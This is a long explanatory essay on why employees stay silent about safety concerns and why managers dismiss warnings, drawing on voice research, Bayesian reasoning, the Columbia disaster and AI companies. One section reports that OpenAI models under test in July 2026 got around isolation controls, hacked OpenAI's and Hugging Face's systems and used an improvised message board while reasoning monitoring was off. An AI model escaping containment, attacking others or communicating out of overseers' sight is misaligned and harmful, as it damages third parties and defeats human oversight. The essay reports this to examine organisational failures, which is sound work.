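Some people never weigh whether to speak up because they already know, or think they know, what one doesn't say to a boss. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, examined these taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In the first of four studies, they interviewed people at a large corporation and found that such beliefs discouraged even suggestions meant to help the company. In the second, they used a survey to check whether the beliefs were common elsewhere.

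*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary of the paper, lists five of them:

- The boss identifies with the way things are done now, and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over the boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will have bad consequences for you.

According to the summary, these beliefs helped to explain silence beyond what other factors already explained.

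Asking staff to raise faults privately lets a manager look into them without having to defend herself, and asking for data spares her many false alarms. But the two rules can combine badly. Suppose a pump engineer notices that the software restarts at odd times. That is a reason to investigate, but it is far from proof. To get proof, she needs the raw logs and some time on the rig. The test lead, who designed the test, controls both. If she won't bring him a half-formed doubt and won't go to anyone else, she has no one to raise it with.

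The demand for solid data is especially hard to meet for warnings about the gravest harms from AI, because nobody can safely test whether those harms would occur. A rule that excludes weak evidence will exclude many of these warnings, including correct ones.

Because people take such rules for granted, they may apply them to a boss who doesn't deserve it. A new test lead who would welcome awkward questions may get none, and he can't easily correct a belief about himself that nobody has mentioned to him.

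### What psychological safety predicts

In 1999 Amy Edmondson, a management researcher at Harvard, defined psychological safety as team members' shared belief that their team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. These risks include asking a question that may sound ignorant, admitting a mistake and contradicting a colleague. In her study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. Teams that did more of this also performed better. A team's confidence in its own ability did not predict learning behaviour once she took psychological safety into account.

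These are associations, and causation could run both ways. Psychological safety may encourage people to admit mistakes, and people who have admitted mistakes without harm will probably come to feel safer.

The belief is also specific to a team. An engineer may speak freely among the four people she works with every day and say nothing in a review chaired by a vice-president. Among aircrew, psychological safety seems to help people speak up within the cockpit or within the cabin, but the head flight attendant's sense of psychological safety doesn't seem to predict speaking up between cockpit and cabin. Many safety warnings in a company also have to pass between groups, from the people who ran a test to the people who decide on a launch.

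Psychological safety also doesn't mean that anyone will act on the concerns people raise. A team can be kind to everyone who raises a problem but fix none of the problems, and its members may eventually stop raising them. Noort and colleagues' recordings showed signs of this even within single flights. A friendly team also can't protect its members from penalties that come from outside the team, such as those set by a clause in an employment contract.

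### When everybody already knows

Someone who is unafraid and expects a fair hearing may still say nothing because she assumes somebody else will speak. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, named this after the bystander effect, in which each witness to an emergency feels less responsible for helping when others are present. The voice bystander effect is almost the reverse of pluralistic ignorance, in which each doubter thinks the others have no doubts.

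In three studies, people were less willing to raise an issue when they thought their colleagues knew about it too, and they felt less personally responsible for doing so. The effect was stronger when those colleagues had good relationships with the manager, presumably because they seemed better placed to speak. The first study was a survey of employees in teams at a Fortune 500 company (132 employees and 25 managers, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations). The second was a laboratory experiment with 163 undergraduates working in a hierarchy, and in the third, 440 American workers responded online to a described situation. According to Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), the result held in all three studies after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking would make a difference. Believing that colleagues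 already know is therefore a separate cause of silence from fear and futility.

Managers can be more likely to hear about a problem when more people know about it, even if each person is less likely to report it. For example, someone who is the only person to know about a fault might have a 50% chance of reporting it. If ten people know and each has only a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming they decide independently.

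However, a simple model from game theory, the volunteer's dilemma, shows how the group as a whole can become less likely to speak. Say that everyone who knows about the fault gains *b* if somebody reports it, and that reporting costs the person who does it *c*, which is less than *b*. Someone who knows alone will report it. If *n* people know and each decides separately, each has an incentive to wait for the others. The balance point comes when the chance that all the others stay silent equals *c/b*, since speaking and waiting are then equally attractive. If each person stays silent with probability *s*, then

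*s*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c/b*

and the chance that nobody speaks is *s*ⁿ, or *c/b* raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). If the cost is half the benefit, this chance is zero for one person, 25% for two people, 42% for five and 46% for ten.

In the model, reporting a problem is equally burdensome for everyone, and nobody discusses it. Two colleagues who ask each other "Will you tell him, or shall I?" have mostly avoided the risk that each leaves it to the other. Giving one named person the job of reporting a fault also helps. Posting the fault in a channel that two hundred people read may leave everyone waiting for someone else to act, if nobody in particular has to respond.

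HuffPost recounts how, in 1989, the captain of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the right engine when the left one was failing. Passengers and flight attendants could see flames coming from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots. That engine failed completely during the approach, and the aircraft crashed into a motorway embankment near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. Those in the cabin may have expected someone else to speak, assumed that the pilots knew which engine was on fire, or felt that it wasn't their place to say. Any of these would have been enough to keep a person quiet, and nobody can tell from the outcome which one did.

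### Silence by rank on an airliner

In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew, who reported staying silent on half of the occasions when they could have spoken up. The table shows figures for each rank, as reproduced in the blog post *Speaking Up?* (2017), which says that all the participants worked for one European airline. A purser is the head flight attendant. The first row shows how often people said they spoke up about safety, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The other rows show the percentage of each rank who gave each reason for staying silent on one occasion they remembered. People could give several reasons.

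| | Captains (261) | First officers (334) | Pursers (307) | Flight attendants (849) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often they spoke up | 87 | 31 | 28 | 58 |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Futility | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Conflict between efficiency and safety | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
| Time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% |
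| Fear of a negative label | 3% | 29% | 21% | 6% |
| Status differences | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |

The average of the first row, weighted by the number of people in each rank, is 52%. This is consistent with the figure of half in the original abstract and slightly higher than the 44% Noort and colleagues reported for earlier studies.

Flight attendants had the lowest rank but reported speaking up about twice as often as the pursers directly above them and the first officers in the cockpit, so low rank alone doesn't explain silence. Among their reasons for staying silent, most pursers mentioned a conflict between efficiency and safety, and 41% mentioned time pressure, which suggests that they felt pressure to keep the flight running smoothly. First officers most often feared damaging a relationship, and they had to go on working in a small cockpit with the captain. Captains are harder to compare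 because the study defined speaking up as addressing people of higher status, and a captain has nobody senior on board.

Flight attendants cited fear of punishment as a reason for staying silent far more often than first officers did, yet they also spoke up more. Both can be true because people gave reasons only for an occasion when they stayed silent, and flight attendants may have been just as afraid when they spoke up. To find out how much fear matters, researchers would need to ask about both kinds of occasion.

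HuffPost reports that the airline's safety training was well above the industry's usual standard, so poor training doesn't obviously explain the silence. It also reports that 48% of the crew had stayed silent at least once, but 48% seems to be the share of occasions on which crew stayed silent. The share of crew who had ever done so could be much higher. All of these figures depend on memory, and crew may have forgotten small doubts that came to nothing.

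### Money and standing at AI companies

A first officer who voices a doubt risks an awkward flight and perhaps a bad report. A critic at an AI company may also risk losing a great deal of money. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned through their work.

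Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) reports that the company also set up a hotline for employees to raise concerns anonymously.

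A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Someone with $2 million of vested equity who sees a 5% chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $100,000. The terms applied to departing employees, so they did not directly penalise an engineer for warning her manager. But they could stop her from explaining why she resigned, which would have made her former colleagues less likely to learn what had worried her.

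In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer noted that the letter came with few specific allegations. One organiser told the *New York Times* that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The agreements may explain the lack of detail, but the signatories might also have had little to disclose. OpenAI's decision to drop the non-disparagement terms couldn't fully settle which explanation is right, because former employees who are free to criticise the company may still be bound to keep its secrets.

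Recent events may also have given OpenAI staff reason to think that speaking up was futile. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, and most employees threatened to quit unless he came back. He returned within five days, and most of the old board then left. An employee who shared the board's worries could reasonably have concluded that she was unlikely to succeed where the board had failed. Her colleagues also had equity to protect, so she couldn't tell from their threat to quit how many of them had private doubts. Platformer describes a similar lesson at older technology companies, which hired idealistic people to build safeguards, prioritized their work for a while, and then gradually cut its funding.

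Fear of a bad reputation seems to matter at AI companies too. In September 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, collected testimonies in which AI company staff described a fear of seeming alarmist. They also said that people who build models get more recognition than people who urge caution, and that teams were becoming more separate. The fear of seeming alarmist is close to what Milliken and colleagues heard from office workers who didn't want to be called troublemakers. If caution does earn less recognition, a cautious employee has less standing to lose by speaking up, but also less to draw on when she wants others to listen. Separation between teams could make reporting more or less likely. People who know that they alone have seen a problem may feel more responsible for reporting it, but they are also less likely to know whom to tell, and fewer employees will see enough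 to become worried.

The people who gave these testimonies chose to speak, so their accounts can't show how common such experiences are. Contented staff have little reason to come forward, and those who are most afraid may not dare to. The same caution applies to the concerns described in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024), a *TIME* article about a report commissioned by the US government. The report's co-author told the magazine that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". But a worried employee may have told her manager many times, so strong concern doesn't necessarily mean silence.

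Privately surveying a random sample of staff would better measure how often people keep doubts to themselves, but anonymity would be hard to guarantee. In a safety team of ten, a respondent's job and length of service may be enough to identify them, and the employees with the most to hide from their managers would have the most reason not to answer.

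## What makes a warning believed or dismissed

When an engineer warns a test lead that the logging software may have missed a pump's stoppages, the test lead has to decide whether to believe her. He may know little about the software, but he knows who she is, what she wants him to do and whether anyone agrees with her, and he will probably use all of this. Some of it is good evidence. A simple calculation shows how much an objection should change the view of a listener who only wants the right answer, and research on managers shows some of the ways real listeners depart from that standard.

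### What one objection is worth

Suppose 2% of the plans that reach a review are unsafe, and a colleague who examines them objects to 60% of the unsafe plans and 6% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 plans, she objects to 120 of the 200 unsafe ones and 588 of the 9,800 safe ones. So 120 of her 708 objections are right, and her objection raises the probability that a plan is unsafe from 2% to about 17%.

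This applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The theorem is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a plan is unsafe start at 2 to 98. She is ten times as likely to object to an unsafe plan as to a safe one, so her objection multiplies the odds by ten, to 20 to 98, which is again a probability of about 17%.

She is a good judge of plans, but five out of six of her objections are wrong because safe plans are so much more common than dangerous ones. A manager who has worked with her for years will remember many false alarms and few correct warnings, so each time she objects, he can reasonably think she is probably mistaken.

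He can reasonably ignore her if checking would cost more than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. Suppose an unsafe pump would cost the company $1 million, and a $50,000 rerun of the test would certainly reveal the fault in time. If nobody has objected, the expected loss from going ahead is $20,000, so the rerun isn't worth the money. Once she objects, the expected loss rises to about $170,000, and the rerun is worth it even though it will probably find nothing. If the rerun cost $300,000, he could reasonably turn her down if she were the only one objecting.

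The answer depends heavily on what he believes about her. If he thinks she objects to 30% of safe plans, when the true figure is 6%, he will put the probability that this plan is unsafe at 3.9% and the expected loss at $39,000, and he won't pay for the rerun. He will have made an expensive mistake even without any ill will towards her. He would make a similar mistake if he thought only one plan in 1,000 was unsafe, because the same objection would then raise the probability to just 1%.

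Experience may not show him that he is wrong. If he ignores her warning and the pump works, he may count it as another false alarm, even though an unsafe pump can run for years before it fails.

### A second opinion or an echo

Suppose a second colleague, with the same record as the first, examines the plan separately and also objects. The odds that the plan is unsafe rise tenfold again, to 200 to 98, which is a probability of about 67%. If he only repeated her objection, he would have done so whether or not the plan was safe, so the probability stays at 17%.

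Most second opinions fall between an echo and an independent opinion. Suppose that when she objects, he copies her half the time and judges for himself the other half. Of the plans she objects to, he will then also object to 80% of the unsafe ones and 53% of the safe ones. His support raises the probability that a plan is unsafe only to 24%, which is much closer to the figure for an echo than to the figure for an independent opinion.

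| What the manager hears | Probability that the plan is unsafe | Expected loss on a $1 million failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, from anyone | 2% | $20,000 |
| One objection | 17% | $170,000 |
| One objection and an echo | 17% | $170,000 |
| One objection and a colleague who copies half the time | 24% | $240,000 |
| Two independent objections | 67% | $670,000 |
| One objection, and no objection from a second colleague who checked and always speaks his mind | 8% | $80,000 |
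| The same, but the second colleague voices only half of his objections | 13% | $130,000 |

The number of objectors doesn't show whether they reached their views independently, so a manager should ask each of them how they reached theirs. Even two people who have never spoken to each other may have made the same mistake if both relied on the same faulty log.

As the last two rows show, a colleague's silence is evidence that a plan is safe only if he has looked at the plan. Even then, it is much weaker evidence if people in that office often keep their doubts to themselves.

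The rates here are invented, and few managers know anyone's true rates. But the calculation shows that whether to believe a warning and whether to check it are separate decisions, though people often treat them as one. If a check takes little time and money and the possible loss is large, a manager should often check a warning that he doesn't believe.

### Challenging the boss's plan

Ethan Burris, a management researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, compared how managers react to two kinds of voice in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), using one field study and two experiments. Challenging voice aims to change accepted policies or practices, and supportive voice defends them. The field study used data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. Managers gave lower performance ratings to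 people who challenged more, and were less willing to back their ideas.

An earlier version of the research suggests why. In UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009), Burris says that people saw challengers as less competent, less dedicated to the organisation and more threatening than employees who supported the status quo.

The field study alone would be hard to interpret, since people who do their jobs badly might also complain more. The experiments help because the researcher decides which kind of voice each participant hears. They give some support to De Dreu and Beersma's prediction that a minority defending existing arrangements is heard more favourably. But the studies measured how managers reacted to ideas and the people who offered them. They don't show that the managers were wrong to reject the ideas, and some of the challenges may have been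 bad.

The three reactions that Burris describes would distort the Bayesian calculation in different ways. A manager who thinks challengers are less competent will overestimate how often they raise false alarms and give their warnings too little weight. Whether a challenger seems dedicated should hardly matter, since an engineer who despises the company can still be right that a pump is faulty. A manager who feels threatened by a challenger may not want to find out whether the warning is correct.

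Based on Burris's results, the engineer would probably annoy the test lead less by saying that one test broke the rules than by saying that two years of tests were wrong. But she would also be telling him less, so he might rerun that one test and never look at the others.

People seem to find criticism harder to take when it concerns their own work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Employees Speak Up, Companies Win* notes that leaders can feel especially threatened when a proposed change involves something they helped create or are responsible for. Objections to a safety test usually go to the person who designed it, who also knows most about whether they make sense. A company can avoid the designer's defensiveness by sending an objection to someone else, but it then loses some of the designer's knowledge.

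Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014), in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, proposed that managers with low managerial self-efficacy, who doubt they can do what people expect of a manager, avoid suggestions from their staff to protect their egos. Two studies supported this. In a field study, managers with low self-efficacy asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, the researchers made some participants feel less capable as managers. These participants were less willing to act on an employee's suggestion and rated the employee lower.

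Morrison and Milliken claimed that managers fear negative feedback, and the experiment is more direct evidence for this than they had. It also suggests a danger in new or fast-growing teams, where someone recently promoted to run tests he doesn't fully understand needs warnings more than an experienced colleague does, but may be less inclined to ask for them.

### Whose warning counts

A manager may fail to credit a warning because of who gives it. Howell and colleagues (2015) asked several hundred credit-union employees how much they spoke up, and asked their supervisors the same about each employee. Among employees who reported speaking up equally often, supervisors gave more recognition to those with higher status, such as full-time staff and members of the ethnic majority, and to those with a central place in the office's informal network. Employees who received more recognition also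 received higher performance ratings a year later.

The comparison relies on employees' own accounts of how often they speak up, and some people probably overestimate this. Overestimation would explain the pattern only if lower-status employees did it more than their colleagues. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (Burris, Detert and Romney, 2013) also compared employees' and managers' accounts, and studied the disagreements between them in their own right. When the accounts disagree, a manager may later say sincerely that nobody warned him, even though an employee remembers telling him twice.

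Asking what a person saw is a better way to judge their warning than relying on their status. Some markers of status, such as ethnicity, have no bearing on whether a report is accurate. Working hours can be a useful guide, because someone who works full time on a rig has usually seen more tests than someone who comes in two days a week. But if the software only restarts at night, the part-time technician on the night shift may be the only one who knows about it.

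### Warnings without a remedy

Many employees think they should bring a solution when they raise a problem, and there is some evidence that this helps. Whiting and colleagues (2012) ran three laboratory experiments in which they varied who spoke up, when, and what the person said, including whether the person recommended a solution. Their results suggest that observers judge an employee's contribution as more constructive when it includes a solution, and that this improves their view of her performance. This finding is about how people rate the speaker, though, and a listener can admire a helpful employee without acting on what she says.

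Managers also have a good reason to prefer warnings that come with a remedy. The rerun in the earlier example was worth $50,000 because it would have revealed the fault in time to repair or replace the pump. If neither had been possible, the rerun would have wasted money, however likely the fault was.

However, demanding a remedy is a poor way to filter warnings, because it removes problems that are hard to solve rather than problems that are unlikely to be real. The person who notices a fault often can't fix it. The engineer can read restart times but may not know how to rewrite the logging software. Offering a remedy also gives the listener something else to reject. If she says that the company should replace the software, the test lead may reply that there is no budget for it, and both may leave the meeting thinking that they have dealt with the matter.

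She could propose a check rather than a fix, such as running the pump for 100 hours with a camera pointed at it. That gives the test lead something specific to agree to, and she doesn't have to know the answer beforehand. But if he is sure nothing could be done about a fault, he may not see the point of looking for one.

### Columbia's wing

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and struck the underside of the left wing. NASA (2013) describes the foam as 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, and moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. Film of the launch showed the strike but not what it had done to the wing.

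Over the next few days, people at NASA and its contractors asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit. The chair of the group that studied launch photographs made the first request to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to ask the military for images. Hale agreed to explore it. A contractor's manager made the second by telephone to another NASA manager. The third came from the engineers assigned to assess the strike, whose co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed a manager in the engineering directorate on 21 January. Besides these requests, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, according to its report as reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

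On 22 January Hale and a colleague each contacted the Defense Department, which began to look into what it could do. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about this and tried to find out who needed the pictures. She found nobody with a formal requirement for them, so she called off the effort. She never traced the request back to Rocha's team, which had gone through the engineering directorate rather than the mission's chain of command. The request therefore looked to the flight's managers like something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

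The engineers, however, took the refusal to mean that they had to show the pictures were mandatory, and they couldn't show how bad the damage might be without pictures. They had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. The same reversal had happened before the Challenger launch. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible, and showed it to a colleague but did not send it.

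Without images, the engineers used a computer model calibrated on far smaller pieces of debris. It predicted serious damage to the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the prediction because the model had overestimated damage before. On 24 January, a manager told Ham's team that the analysis had found no threat to the flight and conveyed little of the engineers' uncertainty.

Status also affected whom managers believed. A respected tile specialist had told them early on that he did not expect a serious problem, and they treated him as an authority on the shuttle's heat protection in general. But he was not an expert on the reinforced carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, where the foam had struck.

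Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The foam had made a hole near the lower half of the eighth carbon panel. Superheated air entered the wing through the hole and melted the aluminium structure, according to the board's report, quoted by Spaceflight Now.

Managers had some reason to think a disaster unlikely, because foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights and all of them had returned. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* records that at the beginning, the shuttle's design engineers were extremely concerned that debris might damage its fragile heat protection. The board also found, in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), that the programme's safety staff, whose job was to question such judgments, often accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support.

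The three requests all followed from the same film of the same strike, so they were not independent opinions that the wing was damaged. They would not have raised a Bayesian manager's estimate from 2% to near certainty. But the engineers were asking for pictures of the wing, not for his agreement that it was damaged. Getting the pictures would have taken planning, some of the crew's time and help from the military. In testimony reported by Furniss, the board's chairman told Congress that NASA's bureaucracy had kept it from accepting one agency's offer to take them.

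The best argument for refusing was that pictures would have been of little use to the crew, however likely the damage was, if nothing could be done about it during the flight. Ham said at a meeting on 21 January that there was not much they could do, but managers had not tested that belief. After the accident, NASA studied a rescue at the board's request and concluded that sending the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough. A rescue might still have failed, and the chairman testified that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. The managers treated the lack of a remedy as a reason not to check for damage, even though nobody was likely to plan a rescue before that check was made.

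### Two emails at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own models were responsible.

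In late September, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier. The newspaper had seen the messages, in which the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

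Despite the headline, the executives did reply, but according to the newspaper they discussed the schedule, not whether the monitoring was good enough. If so, their reply was not the reasoned refusal that Pandolfo and colleagues count as good listening. A better refusal would have told the employees what monitoring the company already had, what it might miss and why executives thought the remaining risk was acceptable. The executives may have explained this in conversations or messages that the newspaper didn't report.

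A spokesman told The New York Times that OpenAI took any security concern seriously, had internal channels for reporting safety issues and recognised a need to move faster. He did not address the two emails in the comments the newspaper printed. The employees spoke anonymously, and the newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The emails reportedly said that monitoring was inadequate, but the newspaper does not say they predicted that models would escape from a test or attack another company, as happened in July. Poor monitoring would not by itself cause an escape, but it would make one harder to notice and stop.

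OpenAI's later findings do support the employees' general point. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had software for monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, but was not running it on the tests involved in the incident. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The version available in the spring may not have done as well, because OpenAI has worked on the software since then, knowing what to look for. It is also unclear whether the employees were writing about these tests or others.

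At least two other warning signs preceded the attack, but nothing OpenAI or the newspaper has published connects them to the emails. In late May, an internal team saw unauthorised internet access and a model using an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

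These warnings failed in different ways. The emails reached the top of the company, where the schedule took priority. The May observation didn't reach the people who needed it. The June alert reached people who could have acted, but they judged it wasn't serious enough. Each warning might have seemed minor to the people who saw it, but the staff complaint, the direct observation and the automatic alert were fairly independent, so together they should have counted for much more than any one of them. With the invented rates used earlier, a third independent warning would raise the probability of danger from 67% to 95%. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI put all three together before the attack.

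Executives may also have heard so many complaints about security that two more did not stand out. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story from November 2026, cites five people who said that some staff had been raising concerns, including with top leaders and the board, since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Much of the concern was that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal the company's technology, which is a different danger from a model escaping from a test. An executive who saw both as security problems might have treated the emails as a repeat of earlier complaints, even though they contained a new claim that someone could have checked. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme identifying and responding to risks.

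Nobody outside the company knows what it would have cost to monitor the tests properly in the spring, so outsiders cannot fully calculate whether it would have been worthwhile. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and made this kind of monitoring compulsory for tests in which its most capable models use tools. It describes the cost and the delay to its research as significant. The executives who answered the emails could not have known that this would happen, but even a small probability of such cost and delay would have justified spending something on a check.

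OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They no longer have to believe such an alert before they act on it. The 30-minute limit applies to alerts from monitoring systems, but not to an employee's email to an executive about a gap in the monitoring.

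## When repeating a warning helps and when it does not

An employee who gets a poor answer to a warning can repeat the warning. Suppose the pump engineer tells the test lead on Monday that the logging software may have missed some stoppages, and tells him again on Thursday. On Friday a colleague who heard her mention it at lunch raises the same worry. The following week a technician on another rig, who has never spoken to either of them, reports that his software restarts whenever his pump stops.

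The test lead has now heard the warning four times. Independent warnings add more evidence than repeated ones, so the engineer's second statement and her colleague's echo should barely change his estimate that the test was faulty, while the technician's report should change it a lot. Repeating a warning can still help, because he may not have been paying attention on Monday. If he takes in half of what people tell him in a busy week, he has a 50% chance of registering a single statement and an 88% chance of registering at least one of three (1 − 0.5³). But experiments suggest that repetition also affects listeners even when they heard the statement the first time.

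### One voice that sounds like several

*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people confuse how often they have heard an opinion with how many people hold it. In the first of six experiments, 177 students read comments from an invented focus group of New Jersey homeowners who had discussed preserving open land. Some read one comment in favour, from a man called Jim. Others read three, either all from Jim or from three different men. The students then estimated how much support the idea had.

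| What the students read | Support in the focus group (1 to 7) | Share of all New Jersey homeowners in favour |
|---|---|---|
| One comment from Jim | 4.66 | 57% |
| Three comments from Jim | 5.43 | 66% |
| One comment from each of three men | 6.22 | 72% |

By repeating himself, Jim raised the estimate for the whole state by nine percentage points. Three separate speakers raised it by 15.

Weaver and colleagues report that, on average, one person speaking three times was 90% as influential as three people speaking once each. That figure seems to compare the estimates themselves, since 66 is about 91% of 72. By the same measure, a single comment from Jim was already 79% as influential as comments from three men. A fairer measure is how much the extra comments added to the effect of one. Jim's repetition added about 60% as much as two more speakers did to the estimate for the state, and about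 half as much to the estimate for the focus group.

Repetition also affected what people said they would do. In another experiment, 60 students imagined advising the music company Napster on whether to hire a chief executive from outside. They were as likely to recommend an outside hire after reading three comments from one employee as after reading one comment from each of three employees. They were less likely to recommend it after reading only one comment.

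Most students in these experiments correctly remembered how many people had spoken, and the results were the same among those who did. Weaver and colleagues even found the effect when the repetition looked like a software fault, and so gave no extra information about what anyone else thought. They showed 305 students an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party, and for some of them the same email appeared three times on the page. Those students estimated support for the writer's view at 44%, compared with 38% among students who saw the email once.

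Weaver and colleagues propose that repetition makes an opinion come to mind more easily, and that people take this familiarity as a sign that they have heard the opinion from many sources. Outside the laboratory, familiar opinions often do come from many sources. A reaction-time test gave the explanation some direct support. Students who had read three comments were quicker to recognise related words such as "tree" and "nature", but this quickness accounted for only a small part of the effect.

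People who already know what a group thinks are harder to mislead, at least at first. When Harvard students read a party member's plea for a more moderate position on abortion, repeating the plea raised their estimate of support for that position from 43% to 63% if the party was an invented Belgian one, but made no difference if it was the Republican Party. Princeton students who knew that their campus opposed professional schools also discounted one student's repeated support for them, but only if the researchers asked straight away. After reading an unrelated article for about five minutes, they gave higher estimates of support if they had seen three comments from that student rather than one.

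While the engineer is talking, the test lead probably knows his team well enough not to mistake her concern for a widespread one. When he writes his report a month later, he may remember only that "people" are worried about the software. That could help her, but a manager who doesn't know the team would be easier to mislead, whether or not she was right.

People can also believe that many others share a worry without sharing it themselves. Weaver and colleagues discuss a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty, in which three arguments for compulsory exams persuaded students no better than one if the same person made all three. Repeating facts may be more effective. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018), 84 people listened to descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Applicant D had six good points and two bad ones, and applicant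 B had three of each. People who heard each fact once rated D at 60 out of 100 and B at 46. When the recording repeated B's good points and D's bad ones, listeners rated the two about equally. Telling listeners to disregard the repetitions didn't remove the bias, and neither did having one speaker do all the repeating.

A meeting that goes over the same reassuring facts several times may therefore leave people more reassured, even though nobody has learned anything. Groups tend to hold meetings like that.

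### The fact that only one person knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. When every member had the full descriptions, 83% of 18 groups chose A.

In the other 38 groups, each member received all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and each got a different two. Each group as a whole still had all the information, and the researchers had warned members that the others might know things they didn't. Only 18% of these groups chose A. In groups where the partial descriptions all favoured B, discussion made the problem worse, raising the share of members who preferred B from 61% to 75%.

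Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile because nobody can see which option is best until the members combine what they know. In an example adapted from Stasser and Titus, three people meet to decide whether to accept the pump's endurance test, and between them they know eleven equally important facts.

| | Known to all three | Known to one person only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts suggesting the pump is sound | 4 | 0 | 4 |
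| Facts suggesting the test missed stoppages | 1 | 6 (two each) | 7 |

Each person starts with four reassuring facts and three worrying ones, and so leans towards accepting the test. If they pooled everything, they would find seven worrying facts and four reassuring ones, and reject it.

Suppose each of them mentions 40% of the facts they know. A fact that all three know has a 78% chance of coming up (1 − 0.6³), but a fact that only one knows has a 40% chance. On average, each person leaves knowing their own three worrying facts and 40% of the other four, or 4.6 worrying facts against four reassuring ones, so the group might just get it right. But Stasser and Titus argue that people also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. If that tendency halves the share of worrying facts they mention, to 20%, without anyone holding facts back on purpose, each person leaves with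 an average of 3.8 worrying facts against four reassuring ones, and will probably still accept the test.

In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of this kind and found that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task*, Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) found that 23 of 44 groups facing a hidden profile chose the right candidate for a university post. But their participants could take notes, and knew that one candidate was best and that every attribute counted equally. People at a safety review don't have that kind of guidance, and may not even know there is something to find, as when OpenAI's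 leaders hadn't heard about the message board.

A fact that only one person knows can't help a group until that person shares it. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that just one member knew, not on how much they discussed facts everyone knew.

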